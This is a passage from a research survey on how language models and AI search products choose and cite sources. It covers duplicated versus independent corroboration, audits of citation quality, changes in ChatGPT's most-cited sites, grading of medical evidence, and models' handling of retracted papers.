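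The researchers trained the model only on newspapers and individuals, so the repair carried over to kinds of source the model had not seen in training. But they tried it on only one small model, with exact copies of short tables. A simple program could delete such copies before the model reads them, whereas web pages that reword one another are harder to detect.

### Copies and corroboration

When sources disagree, a language model should sometimes favor the claim that more of them support. Two people who independently report the same birth date are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, so their agreement is evidence for that date. The second report adds no evidence if it was copied from the first.

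Suppose, with invented numbers, that a registry is right 80% of the time and a social media user 70%, and that only two dates are possible. One user against the registry gives odds for the user's date of

(0.7 / 0.3) / (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58,

or a probability of about 37%. Two independent users give

(0.7 / 0.3)² / (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.36,

or about 58%. A reader should then switch to the users' date. If the second user merely copied the first, the probability remains 37%. The models' switch in favour of two separate users could therefore be reasonable, but the nearly equal switch in favour of one user's duplicated table can't be.

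Naphade tested copying with real web text, using a dataset of 1,635 contested questions with about nine passages each. Four models first answered a question from memory and then received up to ten documents that all opposed their answer. In one condition the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were machine-written rewordings of a single page. The table shows how often the models changed their answers across 200 questions.

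| Model | Different pages | Rewordings of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that repetition can be more persuasive than independent support. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of repetition, because the dataset has only four or five pages on each side of an average question, while a program can produce ten rewordings of any page. When models changed their answers, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different pages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. Each different page may therefore have been more persuasive than each rewording. Still, many versions of one page were often enough to change a model's answer.

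The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained a document on each side. Models changed their answers less often, and for Llama 3.1 70B different pages had more influence than rewordings, though some smaller models still favoured the rewordings in some cases. A search that deliberately includes dissenting pages might therefore offer some protection, as Naphade suggests. Asking the model which document mattered most would help less, because Llama 3.1 70B picked the right document, the one whose removal would change its answer most, on only 26% of questions.

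Different pages may not be independent either, since two news sites can rely on the same press release. Naphade did not trace where the pages' claims came from. A model can't count corroboration properly without information about which pages drew on the same measurements, and a passage from a web page often doesn't include it.

Repetition in a prompt is also distinct from frequency in training, which changes the model's parameters before anyone asks a question. Sarah Kim does not exist, so the models can't have learned a birth date for her in training, and the whole effect arose while they processed the prompt. The two problems need different remedies, since a developer who removes duplicates from the training data can still build a search tool that returns six versions of one article, and cleaning up the search results does not undo what the model learned in training.

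Wide copying can give a claim two advantages over a thorough assessment that appears on only one page. The copies make the claim frequent in the training data, and they may also fill the search results that the model later receives.

### Does the ranking match reliability?

Models' preference for certain publishers would help users if those publishers were more often right. To check whether they are, researchers would need to compare the models' choices with an independent record of accuracy. The available comparisons mostly use measures of prominence instead.

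*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models to judge the authority of 10,000 web domains and compared the results with Google's PageRank, which scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. The rank correlation reached 0.75 for the best model. It usually fell when the models also saw text from the site, so they seem to have relied mainly on what they had learned about the domain names.

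PageRank, like the link measure that Common Crawl uses, doesn't account for why sites link to one another. The correlation therefore shows that models can tell prominent sites from obscure ones, but not that they can tell which sites are accurate.

Yao and colleagues offer some evidence that authority helps. They compiled 120 yes-or-no questions with ten web pages each, and a model answered more accurately when given the pages with the highest authority ratings. But they chose subjects such as medicine and current affairs because unreliable sites often mislead people about them, and they deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites. The result is encouraging for questions of that kind, but it gives little indication of what happens when a prominent site is wrong and an obscure one is right.

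Studies that ask models to rate sources would not answer the question either, because the ratings can differ from the choices models make when they use the sources. Khan and colleagues mention one such study, by Yang and Menczer (2025), in which models scored the credibility of news sources. In their own work, Khan and colleagues found that agreement between ratings and choices varied widely. Schuster and colleagues found that direct questions reversed a significant preference in 38 of 195 cases, and Wan and colleagues found little relation between a passage's credibility rating and its win rate.

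A better test would use outlets that have similar PageRank scores but that professional fact-checkers rate differently for accuracy. Researchers would attribute conflicting claims to these outlets, as Schuster and colleagues did with invented outlets, and see which claims the models accepted. If the models still favoured the more accurate outlets, their preferences would reflect reliability and not only prominence. The test would still measure only an outlet's average reliability, and a generally accurate newspaper can publish a poor article about a single study.

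## What AI search products cite

Many audits of AI search products have the same problem, because they score a whole publisher rather than the page the product cited. The products also combine causes of citation that the experiments above separated. An audit can show how good the cited sources are by some standard, but showing why the product cited them requires further evidence.

### Scores for whole websites

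Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 24,069 conversations that people had with twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 9% were to news outlets. Yang graded the outlets using scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had compiled from several sets of professional ratings, and counted anything above 0.5 as high quality. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's citations to rated outlets, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

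Only OpenAI's first place is secure, because Google and Perplexity switched places when Yang compared answers to English questions and controlled for question type and other differences. In that comparison, Google's models cited fewer high-quality outlets than Perplexity's.

A single score for a whole domain is also imprecise. The news domain that Google's models cited most, indiatimes.com, is rated low quality, but it hosts several publications, including the *Times of India* and the *Economic Times*. About a fifth of the news citations went to unrated outlets, and the 91% of all citations that went to non-news sources were not scored.

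In 1,534 cases where users had picked the better of two answers with news citations, the quality of the outlets cited had no significant association with their choice. Tuning a product to users' ratings may therefore do little to improve the sources it cites.

AI search did less well in a broader comparison. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025 or questions that Google suggested about them. Sources were scored using credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates media outlets. Bing's sources scored highest and Gemini's lowest. Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode fell between Bing and Google, and ChatGPT apparently came below Google.

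This ranking depends heavily on a few websites. The ratings covered only 9% to 29% of the domains each product cited. Wikipedia received about a third of all rated citations, and 41% of Gemini's. Every Wikipedia article gets the same score, −0.9, regardless of its subject. Much of Bing's lead comes from its own site, bing.com, which scores 6.3 and made up 28% of Bing's rated results.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the traffic ranks of the cited sites, a rough indicator of popularity bias. A higher rank number means fewer visitors. The median rank was 713 for ChatGPT and 746 for Google, but 1,362 for Perplexity and above 3,800 for Gemini and Copilot. Most AI products cited less popular sites than Google did, whereas models that recall references from memory favour famous papers. Traffic is a poor proxy for training exposure, and only about half of the domains had a rank, but the result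 suggests that search can lead a model to cite sources it would be unlikely to recall.

### Scores for pages

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, scored the cited pages themselves. They put 100 questions on shopping, research, fact-checking, debates and everyday matters to eight language models with search, three search tools built for AI, and Google. A language model acting as judge then gave each of the 3,996 pages between 1 and 5 points on eight measures. The overall score is

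100 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + freshness + ownership + author + domain authority + layout] / 47.5.

The table shows nine of the twelve systems. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

| System | Overall score | Content: relevance, accuracy, neutrality | Other five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 83.4 | 4.27 | 4.09 |
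| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.12 | 4.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.87 | 4.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.80 | 4.04 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

GPT-5 leads mainly on the other five measures, where the remaining systems hardly differ from one another. These measures reward prominence and presentation. A page scores higher if its domain has a long-standing reputation, if it names its author and owner, and if advertisements don't get in the way. A well-known institution's page will get most of these points whether or not it is good evidence for the claim. On the content measures, GPT-5's lead over Grok is only about 0.15 points.

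The judge is another weakness. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and the researchers used the same pages to set up the judge and to check it. On average, its scores differed from the students' by 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure. Averaging over hundreds of pages reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent preference for a certain kind of page. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, which makes the third-place tool.

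### Scores for kinds of source

Neither audit fully accounts for the subject of the question. A personal blog may be a good source for a recipe but a bad one for a drug dose. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) accounted for the subject in their scoring. They put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies, and got 761,495 citations they could evaluate.

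The score comes from a grid of ten subjects and six kinds of source, such as official institutions, research papers, companies and blogs. Panels of ten specialists per subject checked the grid's values, which run from 1 to 5. A language model assigned each question to a subject and each cited page to a kind of source. The researchers called a source unsuitable if its cell in the grid was 1 or 2.

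By this standard, 27.1% of the citations led to an unsuitable kind of source. GPT-5 had the lowest rate at 8.0%, while Claude Haiku came sixth with 30.1%. For most models, the rate nearly doubled in fields such as medicine and finance, where bad information can do the most harm. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

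The grid rates sources by type rather than by the quality of their evidence, so an official page with outdated advice would pass and a careful analysis on a researcher's own medical blog would fail. Seo and colleagues also could not retrieve the pages behind 37% of the citations. Many of those pages were on forums that block automated visitors, so the share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than reported.

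The researchers separately checked whether the answers matched their sources. GPT-5 misrepresented the page, or made claims the page did not contain, in 42.3% of citations, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku. The researchers describe a trade-off between choosing suitable sources and reporting them faithfully. With only five companies, this pattern could be a coincidence, but GPT-5's results show that a product can cite respectable institutions and still often make claims that the cited pages don't support.

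### The search tool or the model

Seo and colleagues report that the company behind a model accounts for 96% of the variation in source suitability, and they attribute this mainly to the companies' search tools. The figure describes variation among ten models' averages, not among individual citations. Each company had two models, and pairing the ten models at random would still account for about 44% of the variation on average, or (5 − 1)/(10 − 1).

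Still, 96% is well above that, and Yang's data suggest the same thing. On a scale where 1 means identical news citations, models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. But models from the same company usually share training data and methods as well as a search tool, so the search tool may not explain the similarity.

Jin and colleagues separated the two by connecting two DeepSeek models to two search tools. The overall scores in the table are recalculated with the formula above because the published totals use a different scale.

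| Model | Tavily search | Gensee search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without reasoning | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | 85.6 | 83.4 |

Changing the search tool raised the score by 6.4 points for the model without reasoning and lowered it by 2.2 points for the model with reasoning. Jin and colleagues conclude that good search can outperform advanced reasoning, but the two best combinations are nearly tied on this scale. A model can make up for a weaker search tool, at least on these questions.

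Search rank also seems to affect citations differently in a company's programming interface and its public product. The small model that Chen and Koudas tested through the interface rarely cited anything below tenth place. On ChatGPT's website, Jiang and colleagues found that pages below 15th place were still cited 24.0% of the time under GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.0% under GPT-5.5 Instant. Given one cited and one uncited page, their positions alone would identify the cited one only 56% of the time under GPT-5.3 Instant and 62% under GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with 50% for guessing.

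Audits that use programming interfaces may therefore not reflect what the public sees. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, compared the two using the same questions. Through the programming interface, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half the questions and cited 31 domains in the whole audit. ChatGPT cited 641 domains for the English questions alone. This difference may help explain why ChatGPT did poorly in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who used the websites, while OpenAI's models came first in the other audits. The questions and measures also differed between these studies.

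None of the audits graded the search results that the products could have cited but didn't. This is a large omission, because in real conversations ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of its search results, according to Amani and colleagues.

### Sudden changes in ChatGPT's sources

Changes in citations over time offer another way to separate the causes. Training exposure stays the same until a company replaces or retrains a model, while a search index or an instruction can change overnight. Several marketing firms that track ChatGPT's citations have recorded large swings. These firms sell services based on such data and count citations in different ways, so their figures are more useful for showing when a change happened than how large it was.

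Semrush, which sells marketing software, found that citations of both Reddit and Wikipedia fell in September 2025. 5W (2026), a public-relations firm that combined six earlier studies, gives figures for Reddit. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports that the marketing company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT's answers in the United States cited Reddit less and less from March to September 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports a third fall, based on data from the tracking firm Promptwatch.

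| Period | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks in late 2025 | 5W, from earlier studies | Reddit's citation share: about 60% to 10% |
| March to late September 2026 | Ahrefs, 2.4 to 3.8 million answers a month | Answers citing Reddit: 1 in 5 to 1 in 43; Wikipedia: 1 in 7 to 1 in 35; YouTube: 1 in 370 to 1 in 500 |
| July to August 2026 | Promptwatch, sample size not given | Reddit's share of all citations: 3.83% to 0.52% |

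Official and scientific sites rose in the Ahrefs data, while Reddit and Wikipedia fell. PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical papers, rose from 64th to fourth among the most-cited domains, and the Food and Drug Administration entered the list in eighth place. Sites that explain medical research to the public, such as WebMD, fell.

Part of the fall may be because ChatGPT searched less often. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that most free answers to logged-out users involved no search. But less searching alone should have reduced citations of all sites by similar proportions. Reddit's citation frequency fell by about 88%, Wikipedia's by 80% and YouTube's by only 26%, so the mix of sources, or of questions that led to a search, must have changed as well.

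The absolute levels in Ahrefs's data are doubtful. Similarweb, a web-traffic company, estimates that only about 4.5% of ChatGPT's answers to US desktop users contained any citation in February 2026 and 6.8% in May, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*. So ordinary users can't have seen Reddit cited in a fifth of their answers in March. Ahrefs presumably tracks questions that are much more likely to trigger a search.

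Training exposure poorly explains the fall in Reddit citations in August. Promptwatch recorded them at their usual level until 7 August and below 1% by 14 August. Unless OpenAI replaced the model that week, Reddit's exposure in training was the same before and after, as was the quality of its old discussions. Promptwatch warns that a fault in its data collection could have caused the apparent fall.

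Citations also change more gradually without a new model. Chen and Koudas tracked GPT-5.4 nano's citations for 90 days and measured how well the differences between pages of the same website persisted. Consecutive two-week periods shared 40% of this variation, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. The pages a product favours may therefore be hard to predict from its citations three months earlier.

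### What could have caused the changes

A new search supplier, or a change at an existing one, could alter the citations immediately. 5W blames the fall in Reddit citations in late 2025 on "a single Google parameter change", probably the removal of a setting that had let programs request 100 results at once. If ChatGPT's search relied on such programs, it would have lost many lower-ranked Reddit pages. The timing fits, but 5W reports no test of this explanation.

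Other data cast some doubt on how much ChatGPT depends on Google. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, Google's first five pages of results contained only 9.4% of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant cited and 6.4% of those that GPT-5.5 Instant cited, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*. The researchers searched Google for the users' original questions, whereas ChatGPT rewrites them before searching. But Ahrefs' *ChatGPT May Scrape Google, but the Results Don't Match* reports low overlap for the rewritten queries too. Google may supply some of the candidate pages without determining which ones ChatGPT cites.

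Google also does not fully explain the 86% fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit in August 2026. Reddit's citations fell in Google's own products over the same period, which could point to a shared cause, but they fell by only 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode.

Licensing deals could lead a company to favour its partners. Among the 200 domains that ChatGPT cited most, OpenAI's licensing partners received 7.5% of citations in March, 15.8% in July and 12.5% in late September, according to Ahrefs data reported by Infobae. In Yang's figures from 2025, 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models went to the Associated Press and 7.0% to the *Financial Times*, both of which had content agreements with OpenAI. Google's models gave the Associated Press 2.0%, and the *Financial Times* was not among their top 20. OpenAI's high score for news quality may therefore reflect its contracts as well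 as any judgement of the outlets.

Reddit's fall doesn't fit this explanation. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* notes that Reddit has had a data agreement with OpenAI since May 2024. Such a deal can give a model access to a source without leading to visible citations. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* found that GPT-5.2 received many Reddit pages through a separate channel but cited only 1.93% of them, compared with 88.46% of pages from the general search channel. The second figure is far above the rate Amani and colleagues measured, so the two studies must count search results differently.

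New models change what ChatGPT cites. The consultancy Resoneo analysed 27,000 answers to 400 daily prompts and found that the average answer cited 15 domains, down from 19, after GPT-5.3 Instant became the default in early March 2026 (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Search Is Citing Fewer Sites, Data Shows*). The marketing firm Writesonic put the same questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking and found that they had only 7% of their cited sources in common. In its small sample, 8% of GPT-5.3's citations were to brands' websites, compared with 56% of GPT-5.4's (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT's Default & Premium Models Search The Web Differently*).

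Much of this difference arises before the model sees any pages. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking restricted 25.1% of its first queries to a particular website, and 54.7% of its later ones. Models also differ in which languages they search in. For Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 96.8% of runs, while GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English about two thirds of the time. A model that searches only in English will rarely find a Chinese source, even a good one.

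A deliberate policy of favouring original sources would explain the rise of PubMed and the fall of explanatory sites. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* argues that OpenAI uses searches restricted to particular websites to keep out spam and poor sources. This is an outsider's interpretation, and it is hard to separate OpenAI's policy from the model's behaviour, because the model writes the queries but OpenAI trains it to write them.

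No single explanation covers all the changes. The fall in late 2025 may have begun with Google. The slower shift during 2026 is consistent with a new model and new ways of searching. The drop in August, if real, looks like the result of a change in how OpenAI finds or selects sources. PubMed's rise suggests that a company can get its product to cite more original research within months. But PubMed lists weak studies alongside strong ones, so citing it more often doesn't necessarily mean citing better evidence.

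*The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) ranks Wikipedia first, with 10.1% of all citations to the top 50 sites. We can't tell from this figure whether the site has recovered since September, because the earlier figure measured the share of answers that cited Wikipedia. The list is still changing fast. Nine of the 50 sites were not on it a month earlier, and the second-placed site lost 32% of its citations in that month.

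### Prominence in the crawl and a site too new for the training data

If training exposure determined which websites a search product cites, sites that are prominent in Common Crawl should receive more citations. Surfer, another marketing firm, found almost no link between prominence in the crawl and citations. This is only weak evidence against the exposure explanation, because prominence in the crawl is a poor guide to what remains after filtering. SE Ranking analysed 129,000 domains and found that the number of other sites linking to a domain was the best predictor of whether ChatGPT cited it. This seems to conflict with Surfer's result, but it calls for the same caution.

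Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that a page with one standard deviation more sites linking to it had 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. Neither result separates the effect of training from that of search rank, which links can also affect. They also collected the link data after the citations, so some of the links may have resulted from the attention the citations brought.

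Grokipedia provides a cleaner test because it launched after GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI gives as 31 August 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia, written by its Grok model, about two months later, in October. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in tests with more than a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects. The model's main training data can't have contained the site, so search must have supplied it. *The Verge* reported that other chatbots cited Grokipedia too.

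A source therefore needs no training exposure to receive a retrieved citation, but exposure may still affect whether a model chooses a familiar site over an unfamiliar one. A search on a well-covered subject will usually return several sites that the model knows and may prefer, while on an obscure subject Grokipedia may have one of the few detailed pages available. The model may also respond to the name's resemblance to Wikipedia's, as the model trained by Gao and colleagues responded to an invented address.

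Researchers would need the full search results for each question to tell these possibilities apart. They could then check how often GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia when Wikipedia was also in the results, and repeat the test with the names swapped. Grokipedia may appear often in the training data of models trained on text from after October 2025, so the comparison requires a model with an earlier cutoff.

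## Medical evidence, where quality is graded

PubMed, which ChatGPT cited more and more often during 2026, lists reports on single patients alongside trials with thousands. Medical researchers grade a study by its design, and those who write systematic reviews, which gather and combine the studies on a question, rate how certain the combined result is. These grades measure the quality of evidence independently of a paper's fame.

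### How medicine grades evidence

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version of the scale for single studies and reviews.

| Level | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomised trials with consistent results |
| 1b | One randomised trial with a precise result |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies |
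| 2b | One cohort study, or a low-quality randomised trial |
| 3a, 3b | Systematic review of case-control studies; one case-control study |
| 4 | Case reports, case series, and poor cohort or case-control studies |
| 5 | Expert opinion |

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In a cohort study, they follow people who did or did not receive the treatment for reasons of their own, so the treated group may have been healthier to begin with. In a case-control study, they compare the histories of people who already have a disease with those of people who don't. A case report has no comparison group.

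A second system, GRADE, rates the evidence behind a single conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, imprecise or contradictory. Cochrane, an international non-profit that publishes systematic reviews, uses GRADE, and one review can contain several ratings. Cochrane's review of cholera vaccines has high-certainty evidence that two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduce cases by 37% after one year, but only moderate-certainty evidence for a 64% reduction after two. The two trials behind the second figure had conflicting results, with reductions of 76% and 45%.

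A paper's fame can be a poor guide to the grade of its evidence. A French study from 2020 reported promising results for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against COVID-19. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and everyone knew who was taking the drug. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) included the study among the ten most-cited retracted papers they used to test AI tools in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Some Cochrane reviews of randomised trials have fewer than ten citations. Testing which of two such papers a model cites would help to separate the effect of exposure in training data from the effect of evidence quality.

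### Clinical questions and famous reviews

No study has yet given models such a pair, but Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested whether models answer questions about famous reviews more accurately. They had GPT-4o write questions from 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, and 289 guideline documents in ordinary prose from medical societies and insurers. The questions had fixed answers. One, for example, asked whether adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy improves five-year survival in cervical cancer (yes). When the researchers checked 100 of the Cochrane questions by hand, 86 fully matched the abstract.

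Without any documents to consult, GPT-4o-mini answered 94.0% of the heart association questions correctly, 60.3% of the Cochrane questions and 56.3% of those from prose guidelines. GPT-5 reached 67.8% on the Cochrane questions. Always answering "yes" to the Cochrane questions would have scored about 61%, roughly the same as GPT-4o-mini and about seven percentage points below GPT-5.

The heart association questions included a rating task that bears more directly on the quality of evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence at an average of about 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations with the strongest support and 3.6 to 3.8 for those with the weakest. The order was right, but the differences were small. The wording of the recommendations may also have influenced the ratings, since the association uses "is reasonable" for moderate recommendations and firmer language for stronger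 ones.

On the Cochrane questions, accuracy rose with the number of citations the review itself had received. GPT-5 answered 59.1% correctly for reviews with fewer than ten citations and 79.1% for the most-cited group. GPT-4o-mini rose from about 50% to nearly 80%. For GPT-5, the fitted relation was

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.293 × log(1 + citations).

Each unit of the logarithm therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.293, or 1.34. Wang and Chen describe this as an increase of roughly 30% for each doubling of citations, which is right only if they used logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms, a doubling adds about 22%, which fits their results better. Suppose a typical review has 5 citations in the lowest group and 200 in the highest. Starting from 59.1%, the predicted figure for the more cited review is 80% with natural logarithms and 86% with base 2.

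Older reviews have had more time to collect citations, so the researchers also compared accuracy by year of publication. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 65% for reviews from 2010 to 2015 and did not rise steadily with age. This makes age an unlikely explanation, though an analysis that included citations and year together would be a stronger test. The researchers report no control for the certainty of the evidence.

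The type of answer could also explain part of the relation. GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 76% of the questions where it was "yes", 65% where it was "no" and only 37% where it was "no evidence". Reviews that find no evidence may attract few citations. Suppose, with invented proportions, that the answers are 50% yes, 25% no and 25% no evidence among little-cited reviews, but 75%, 20% and 5% among famous ones. GPT-5's accuracy would then be

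- 0.50 × 76% + 0.25 × 65% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 64% for little-cited reviews
- 0.75 × 76% + 0.20 × 65% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 72% for famous reviews

The mix of answers alone would produce 8 of the 20 percentage points. Famous reviews may also cover treatments whose effects are settled and widely described in textbooks, which would make the questions easier whether or not the review was in the model's training data.

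Answering a question about a review is also different from citing it. GPT-5 might correctly answer that a treatment works because a textbook in its training data said so, yet be unable to name the review that established it. The result fits the earlier finding that models reproduce the details of highly cited papers more accurately, but it does not show that GPT-5 would cite a famous review instead of a better one.

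Access to PubMed helped GPT-5, but much less than access to the right paper. Wang and Chen retested it on 500 questions it had got wrong, adding the three PubMed abstracts closest in meaning to each question but leaving out the original review. GPT-5 answered 23% correctly, compared with 79% when given the review's own abstract and 10% when given a random one, so PubMed's contribution was nearer 13 points than 23. Wang and Chen estimate that GPT-5 would score 75.2% on the full set with PubMed. They add 23% of the 32.2% it got wrong to the original 67.8%, which assumes that the abstracts never turn a right answer into a wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini they report a larger rise, from 60.3% to 79.9%.

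### Weighing the studies behind a review

The review's abstract contained the reviewers' conclusion. Polzak and colleagues instead gave models the original studies, to test whether they would reach the same conclusion. Three annotators turned conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". They received the full text of each relevant study where it was freely available, and otherwise the abstract.

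DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Overall, the models agreed with the reviewers more often as the certainty of the evidence rose. They did worst when the reviewers judged the effect uncertain, often answering "no difference" instead. A doctor would read the two answers very differently, because "no difference" implies that researchers have compared the treatments well enough to know.

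One question concerned a trial in English schools that compared daily COVID-19 tests with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been near an infected person. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference". It relied on a figure for symptomatic infections, although the question asked about all infections, and did not mention the missing test results.

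Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak findings. The school trial supports this, but the overall trend is harder to interpret because questions with the answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" were concentrated among those with low-certainty evidence. The models' tendency to avoid these answers could therefore produce much of the trend.

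The researchers also found that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.45% of questions when every study agreed with the reviewers and on 41.21% when none did. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which studies agreed, by asking it to answer each question from one study at a time. If the model misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing. For questions with only one study, measuring agreement was nearly the same as testing whether the model could answer the question correctly.

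A more detailed prompt, with instructions to note each study's design and size and grade it with the scale above, did little to help. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3 did almost 20% worse than it had without the added detail. Models fine-tuned on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that models from early 2025 and before did not discount weak studies enough, but it does not show that they ignored study design altogether. To test that, researchers could give a model the same result twice, attributed once to a large randomised trial and once to a small study without a comparison group, and see whether its answer changed.

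### When a journal withdraws a paper

Retraction separates a paper's quality from its exposure in training data more clearly than any grade does. When a journal retracts a paper for fraud or serious error, the paper loses its standing as evidence, but what a trained model has learned from it stays in the model's parameters. Retraction does not always discredit a paper's findings, however. A much-cited 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet is on the list of retracted papers that Labenbacher and colleagues used, but its researchers published a corrected analysis with similar results.

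Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models that could not search the web. He used 161 papers from various fields that had attracted unusual attention online and had all been retracted before October 2023. He gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. The answer was no for 82% of the papers with GPT OSS 120B, 84% with Gemma 3 27B and 88% with DeepSeek R1. The models' training data went up to mid-2024 or later, so it probably included news of many of these retractions.

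All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, while independent guesses at the same rates would have produced fewer than one such case, so the models had learned something about retractions. Their answers may understate how much, because the prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction.

The models rarely claimed that a sound article had been retracted. When Thelwall gave three models the full text of 34,070 sound articles from eight journals, they made 55 false claims of retraction, or 0.11% of about 49,000 usable answers. Another 47,000 answers were missing or in the wrong format. But few people discuss ordinary journal articles, so the models were unlikely to associate these with a scandal.

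Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included the 50 most-cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt (a German anaesthetist with a record number of retractions), 50 of his papers that have not been retracted, and papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The chatbots seem to have associated the retractions more strongly with Boldt than with particular papers.

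Models also fail to mention that a paper is retracted or questionable when nobody asks. In an earlier experiment, Thelwall and four colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or any of the known concerns.

A model can't use its own criticism to avoid bad papers if it flags errors in nearly every article. Thelwall asked the three offline models whether the articles in his comparison set contained clear errors of method. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged between 58% and 95%, depending on the journal. The few reported errors that he checked by hand were sometimes wrong and sometimes trivial.

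### Removing a claim from a model

Developers could try to make a model forget what it learned from a retracted paper. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the open corpus behind the Olmo models. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. The training minimised

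average log P(answer) for claims to forget − λ × average log P(answer) for claims to keep,

where P(answer) is the probability that the model gives the answer in the paper, and λ sets how much weight to put on preserving other knowledge.

One method reduced the share of questions that an Olmo 3 model answered in line with the retracted papers from 87.9% to 44.6% for the wording used in training, but only from 84.6% to 78.5% for a second wording. Training on the second wording instead carried over better, with the share for the first wording falling to 54.9%. Another method removed most of these answers from a Llama model in both wordings, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 64.8% to 51.1%.

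The high scores before training don't show how often models in general retain retracted claims, because Paul and colleagues kept only questions that the Olmo model answered consistently. The comparison between wordings is more informative and suggests that a developer could block a claim in the tested wording but leave the model able to repeat it in other words.

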